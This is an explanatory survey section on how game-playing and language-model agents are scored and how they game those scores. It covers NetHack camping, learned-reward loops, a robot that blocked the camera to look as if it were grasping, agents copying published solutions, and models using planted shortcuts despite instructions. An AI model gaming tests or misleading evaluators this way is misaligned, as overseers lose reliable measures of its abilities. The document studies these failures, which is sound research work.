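Researchers can judge a game-playing agent by whether it wins, how far it gets, how people rate its play or how efficiently it finishes. Each of these measures exposes some cases where an agent repeatedly collects points without advancing, but each also takes work to apply, and an agent can find ways to do well on it without playing well. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from outside the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), because Atari papers rarely report anything except points.

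### Wins before points

The General Video Game AI competition, which began in 2014, tests agents on small video games that their programmers haven't seen. In each game, it ranks agents by how often they win. It breaks ties by points, and any remaining ties by time.

This can reverse a ranking by score. An example is the version of the earlier invented game in which finishing the level ends the game, if finishing counts as a win.

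| Agent | Wins | Average score | Rank by score | Rank with wins first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops for four minutes, then finishes | 100% | 16,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Loops throughout | 0% | 15,000 | 2 | 4 |
| Finishes at once | 100% | 4,000 | 3 | 2 |
| Tries to finish at once, often fails | 60% | 2,400 | 4 | 3 |

The agent that only loops drops from second place to last, behind one that fails in four games out of ten. But the agent that loops for four minutes before finishing stays in first place, because the ranking compares points before time. Comparing time first would put the fast finisher at the top, but it would also penalise a player who stops to pick up fruit in Kangaroo, which is wrong if the goal is to earn the most points while saving the baby.

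The competition then gives each agent a fixed number of ranking points for its place in each game, starting with 25, 18 and 15 for the top three, and adds them up. This keeps an enormous score in one game from dominating the total the way Atlantis dominates an average of Atari scores. But tiny differences can count as much as large ones. If one agent wins 61 of 100 plays of a game and another wins 60, the first ranks higher regardless of score, although each win rate has a standard error of about five percentage points.

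Ranking by wins also works only if every game can be won. The rules of the competition's games define a win, but Asteroids and Video Pinball have no win condition. For Atari games with a task, such as Private Eye, someone would have to define a win and write a program to detect it. If no agent wins a game, agents are still ranked on it by points.

### A contest that nobody won

In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the player has to descend through about 50 levels full of monsters, fetch an amulet and return to the surface, which players call ascending. Every game has a new dungeon, and a player whose character dies has to start again from the beginning. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) report in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* that the organisers of the 2021 competition ranked agents by number of ascensions, then by median score, then by mean score. No agent came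 close to ascending, so the median score decided the contest.

NetHack gives points for descending, collecting gold and killing monsters, among other things. According to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring agents learned to "camp" on the early levels and kill monsters repeatedly instead of working towards ascension. Not all of them learned this, however. The top three entries were hand-written programs, and Hambro and colleagues describe some agents' restriction to the upper levels as intentional. Discounting and reward clipping can't explain a strategy that a programmer chose, so camping in NetHack is better evidence of a faulty measure than most of the Atari cases.

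Using the median probably encouraged camping. Agents in the contest had to play many starting characters, including weak ones such as tourists and healers. A brilliant game with a strong character barely affects the median, but keeping the weak characters alive longer can raise it. The upper levels are safer but have little food, which Hambro and colleagues think is partly why so many characters starved. Some agents also deliberately ended a game once they reached a certain score, to avoid running out of time.

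But staying near the entrance can be sensible preparation. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) reports that the winning program, AutoAscend, stayed on the first dungeon level until its character reached experience level 8, then descended quickly. Characters gain experience levels mainly by killing monsters, and each level makes them stronger. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) found two patterns in 3,402 of AutoAscend's games. In some, the program descended fairly deep, reaching dungeon level 11 at most. In others, it spent a very long time on the first level and never got much further before the game ended.

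AutoAscend's median score was 5,300, only just above what NetHack players consider a beginner's score. *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023) still ranked it above every other agent two years later. One in 20 of AutoAscend's games with a Valkyrie, a strong warrior, scored over 30,000 points. A player can win with as few as 12,200, so these games outscored the lowest-scoring possible win without coming close to winning. A proxy is hackable when a loss can outscore a win in this way. Such reversals aren't typical, because winning human games averaged 6.98 million points in a sample of 20,000, but some experts try to win with as low a score as possible.

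### Milestones

A milestone is an event that shows progress, such as entering a new room or completing a level. In Kangaroo, completing the level separates agents that reach the joey from those that stay below punching monkeys. Counting each milestone only once prevents an agent from raising its total by repeating it.

A measure of progress must count each advance only once. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned a reward for moving closer to its destination. The agent learned to circle the destination at varying distances, collecting the reward on each approach without ever arriving. A measure based on the closest point the agent had reached would have stopped rising after the first approach.

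*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tests language models in six game environments and measures their progress by milestones. In Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, an agent's result is the share of achievements it completes, such as finding a new resource or making a tool. In several simpler environments, an agent gets 100 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. NetHack required a different measure because an agent that hardly ever completes the game would almost always get 0. Paglieri and colleagues rejected the game's own score because people's winning scores range from a few hundred thousand to several million points.

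Instead, they used records of human games to estimate how often players who reached a given stage went on to win. Let $d$ be the deepest dungeon level that an agent reaches and $x$ its highest experience level. Its progression is

$$\text{progression} = \max\bigl(p_{\text{dungeon}}(d),\; p_{\text{experience}}(x)\bigr),$$

where each $p$ is the share of human players at that level who eventually won. For example, suppose that 3% of the people who reached dungeon level 5 won, and 5% of those who reached experience level 8. An agent that reached both would get 5%. Paglieri and colleagues set the first level of each kind to 0% and winning to 100%.

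Repeatedly killing weak monsters raises the score without limit, but it raises progression only when the character gains an experience level. Each early level takes about twice as many experience points as the one before, so this tactic soon stops being worthwhile. Agents can still gain some progression this way, and a later experiment suggests that some do.

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) compared language models that played NetHack by choosing single game commands with ones that chose "skills". A skill is a small program that carries out many commands to do something like explore a level or fight a monster. The researchers trained some of the models with the change in NetHack's score as the reward. These are their averages for one small model, Qwen-3.5-4B.

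| Agent | Score | Progression | Deepest dungeon level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single commands, untrained | 36 | 0.29% | 1.17 |
| Single commands, trained | 335 | 1.94% | 1.54 |
| Skills, untrained | 216 | 1.49% | 2.45 |
| Skills, trained | 675 | 4.36% | 5.51 |

The agent trained with single commands has a higher score and progression than the untrained agent with skills, but it didn't get as deep into the dungeon. Since progression uses the better of the two levels, most of its 1.94% presumably came from experience gained near the entrance. Progression therefore still rewarded camping, though far less than the score can. In the trained agent with skills, all three figures rose, so training on the score doesn't always lead to camping.

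An agent could also exploit the progression measure by running straight down the stairs. People who reach dungeon level 10 have usually built up a strong character, which is why a fair number of them go on to win. An agent that rushes there gets the same credit even if it is about to die. Paglieri and colleagues tested models that had not been trained on the measure, so their results don't show how far an agent could exploit it.

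OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model in the first tests, averaged 1.57% progression over five games. This means roughly that people who had got that far rarely won, not that the model got 1.57% of the way through NetHack. Cupiał and colleagues found that skills raised the average progression of 14 untrained models from 0.69% to 1.98%. The dungeon level shows the improvement much more clearly. GPT-5 reached level 4 in 84% of its games with skills and 3% without them, although all these agents were still far from winning.

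Paglieri and colleagues could build this measure because a large set of human NetHack games with known outcomes already existed. An Atari version would need similar records for every game, or a simpler list of levels and rooms. Someone would also have to write and check a program for each game that reads the current level or room from the console's memory or the screen. Researchers who both make the list and train the agent could choose milestones that suit it.

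### Asking people which play is better

A person can see that a boat is going in circles without first defining a lap. Researchers have used such judgements to train agents as well as to assess them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues repeatedly showed a person two short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. They then fitted a reward function to the answers and trained the agent on it.

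The usual method assumes that the person adds up the reward within each clip and tends to prefer the higher total. If $\hat r(s)$ is the estimated reward for being in situation $s$, the probability of preferring clip $A$ to clip $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_{s \in A} \hat r(s) - \sum_{s \in B} \hat r(s)\Bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the totals are equal, the person is equally likely to choose either clip. If $A$'s total is higher by 2, the person chooses $A$ about 88% of the time. The program adjusts $\hat r$ until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

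Borja Ibarz and colleagues used learned rewards on Atari games in *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari* (2018), and two of their agents found new loops. One, described earlier, stayed at the top of a ladder in Montezuma's Revenge. The other, in Private Eye, walked left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and its learned reward kept rising although it earned no points in the game.

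*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* attributes the ladder loop to how people compare clips. A person may well prefer a clip of the agent climbing towards the key, even though the agent doesn't succeed within the clip, because the ladder leads to the key. The program is designed as if people judged only what happens within the clip, so it learns that being on the ladder is good in itself. The paper calls this treating a means as an end.

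Its model of people's choices adds the value of the future from the clip's last situation, $V(s_T)$, to the reward within the clip. If people choose this way but the program fits the simpler formula, which leaves out $V(s_T)$, the fitted reward can equal $V$ plus a constant. This happens when each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting point and enough comparisons link all the situations. The agent is then rewarded for how promising a situation is on every step it stays there. With longer clips, the fitted reward is a mixture of the true reward and $V$.

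An example in the paper shows how even a small amount of this mixing can lead to very bad behaviour. The agent starts in a waiting area, passes through a stepping stone and reaches a goal, which sends it back to the waiting area. The true reward is 0 for waiting, −1 on the stepping stone and a large number, say 20, at the goal. Each attempt to leave the waiting area succeeds 1% of the time, so the agent spends about 100 steps there on average. Suppose the learned reward is right everywhere except on the stepping stone, where it is 1.

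| Policy | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going to the goal | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stay on the stepping stone | −1 | 1 |

The learned reward for the stepping stone is only a twentieth of the reward for the goal, but the agent can collect it on every step, while it can't return to the goal often. Staying on the stepping stone therefore maximizes the learned reward, even though it is the worst possible policy by the true reward. Montezuma's Revenge had the same structure in the experiment, since completing the level ended the game while the ladder was always available.

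This is a plausible explanation of the ladder loop, but the paper proves it only for the simple example and warns that its formal definition is probably too strict for real settings. The explanation also covers only part of the agent's behaviour in Private Eye. The agent sometimes jumped towards the suspect and missed, which suggests that the program had also learned to reward near misses, a different mistake from rewarding a step on the way to success.

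An agent can also exploit what people cannot see. In one of Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people watched through a single camera to judge whether a robot was grasping an object. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. Christiano and colleagues fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

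These failures mainly show the risk of using a learned copy of people's judgement as the reward. A person who watched the finished Montezuma's Revenge agent for a minute would have noticed that it never left the ladder. Human judges are therefore useful for assessing agents, because they can spot loops that nobody anticipated. However, they may disagree when a game's goal is unclear, and watching a sample of games from every agent in every training run would take far longer than recording the score.

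### Finishing in few actions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark by the ARC Prize Foundation, scores agents on how many levels they complete and how many actions they use compared with people. It consists of original games with several levels each. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games.

Under the rule the Foundation published at launch in March 2026, an agent gets credit for a level only if it completes it. If a human baseline needs $h$ actions and the agent needs $a$, the credit is

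$$\text{credit} = \min\left(1, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

An agent that uses twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that uses ten times as many gets 1%. This measure differs from a human-normalised Atari score, which compares points and has no upper limit.

Under this rule, an agent gets no credit for looping to raise its score. In the invented game, the fastest route to the end takes 900 decisions, and the agent that loops for four minutes before finishing takes 4,500. If people also need 900, the looping agent's credit is $(900/4{,}500)^2$, or 4%, while the agent that takes the fastest route gets 100%. Ranking by wins first put the looping agent ahead.

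Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in the benchmark's first six months. The Foundation's paper listed a best result of 0.37% at launch, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and an April revision put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. In July, the Foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. On 3 September, it published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

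The same model got both September results, but with different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to the game, for example by sending it each screen and controlling how much of the earlier play it can still see. The lower result comes from the Foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The higher one comes from its Provider Adapter harness, which used features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. Changing the harness added 37.2 percentage points, more than the 32.5-point difference between Claude Opus 5 in July and GPT-6 Astra on the Standard harness.

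The Foundation uses the Standard figure to compare models, which seems right, because the 99.9% figure would compare OpenAI's model and software with another company's model alone. But 99.9% is still a real result for the whole system, and a person playing the games can remember earlier moves without special software. OpenAI announced that its model "saturates" the benchmark, while the Foundation said it was not claiming that the model had reached general intelligence. As with Atari scores and their time limits, the result means little unless the test conditions are reported with it.

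A single percentage also combines two kinds of failure: leaving levels unfinished and using too many actions. If every level counted equally, an agent could get 62.7% by completing about 63% of the levels as efficiently as people, or by completing all of them with 26% more actions than the baseline. Publishing the number of completed levels separately would show which was closer to what happened. Because extra actions lower the score, an average person wouldn't necessarily score 100%, even though people can solve every game. Someone who completed every level with 1.5 times as many actions as the baseline would get 44%.

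Agents can exploit this rule too. It counts actions in the game but not the computation between them, so an agent can use as much computation as its budget allows before each move. Practice on similar games could also help an agent guess a game's rules. The Foundation partly guards against this by verifying results on games it keeps private.

Counting actions would be a poor measure of progress in many Atari games. Players of Freeway often have to wait for a gap in the traffic, and most of the task in Space Invaders is surviving. Action counts would work better in games with a fixed destination, such as Montezuma's Revenge, as long as people had played each level to provide a baseline. Even there, the count would include time spent waiting for barriers and floors that switch on and off.

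### Checking whether the benchmark measures the skill

When progress is measured by completed tasks instead of points, an agent may still complete them without the intended skill. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, which covers benchmarks for work such as software repair and web research. They argue that a score supports a claim about an ability only if the agent couldn't have succeeded without that ability. They call this *protocol validity* because it depends on both the task and everything the agent can see and do during the test.

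They examined 2,385 records of agents' runs from 15 benchmarks. For each suspicious run, a language model looked for evidence of three things:

1. The test made a shortcut available, such as a published solution.
2. The agent used it.
3. The agent received credit for the result.

Where possible, they also measured how much the shortcut added, which they call the *Mislead gap*:

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}.$$

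Here $S_{\text{exploit}}$ is the score with the shortcut and $S_{\text{intended}}$ is the score on the same task without it.

Shao and colleagues found that 67% of the runs they examined in Frontier Science, a set of research problems, were misleading, mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the problem and copied its solution. They examined only the 494 successful runs out of 960, so the percentage describes how agents succeeded rather than how often they tried to cheat. In another benchmark, AutoLab, the rate was 66.7%, or 24 of only 36 runs. The rate was below 22% in every other benchmark, and in several they found no misleading runs. For five benchmarks, they had selected suspicious runs in advance, so those rates don't show how common misleading runs are overall.

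The language model's verdicts were fairly reliable. On 53 runs that people had also labelled, 94% of those it flagged as misleading were copied solutions, but it missed about a quarter of the copied ones. The Mislead gap ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 in the five cases where it could be calculated, on a scale where 1 is full marks. The gap of 1.00 came from a benchmark that gave full marks to an empty submission. The Atari equivalent is an agent that never serves in Tennis and still beats the human baseline. The 0.447 figure is less certain because it compares runs that closely followed a source paper with other runs, and the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

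This audit could find an Atari agent that exploits a bug, such as the blinking platforms in Q\*bert. It works less well for score loops, because it relies on the intended way of playing scoring less. In Kangaroo, the agents that punched monkeys averaged fewer points than the agents that saved the baby, so the gap is negative, even though the monkey-punching agents' score was misleading about whether they could complete the level.

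Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts themselves so they would not have to search for unknown ones. They gave language models a set of text games, including Wordle and Battleship, and access to a simulated file system. Depending on the game, the files contained a hidden solution or source code with a bug, or let the model read or change an opponent's instructions. A program automatically detected when a model used one of these shortcuts.

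A model's *hack rate* is the share of runs in which it used a planted shortcut at least once. In the main test, a run is several games in a row. Its *hack-free win rate* is the share of games it won, counting only games in which it used no planted shortcut. Across 12 models, the hack rate averaged 17.2% and the hack-free win rate averaged 52.1%. Most models used shortcuts more often as a game became harder. Telling models not to hack reduced the hack rate but didn't bring it to zero.

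Reporting the two rates side by side is more informative than reporting a win rate that includes the shortcuts, but the hack-free win rate can overstate the skill of a model that cheats when it is about to lose. Suppose a model plays ten easy games without shortcuts and wins nine. In ten hard games, it uses a shortcut in eight and loses the other two. Its hack-free win rate is 9 out of 12, or 75%. If it would have lost the eight shortcut games without the shortcut, its win rate over all the games would have been 9 out of 20, or 45%. Rerunning the same games with the shortcuts removed would give a fairer figure.

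Researchers could use the same technique in Atari games whose rules they can modify. They could add a bonus that keeps reappearing, record how often each agent goes back for it, and report that rate beside the share of games in which the agent completes the level. This would show how easily a learning method falls into a loop they added, but not whether the agent had found one they didn't know about.
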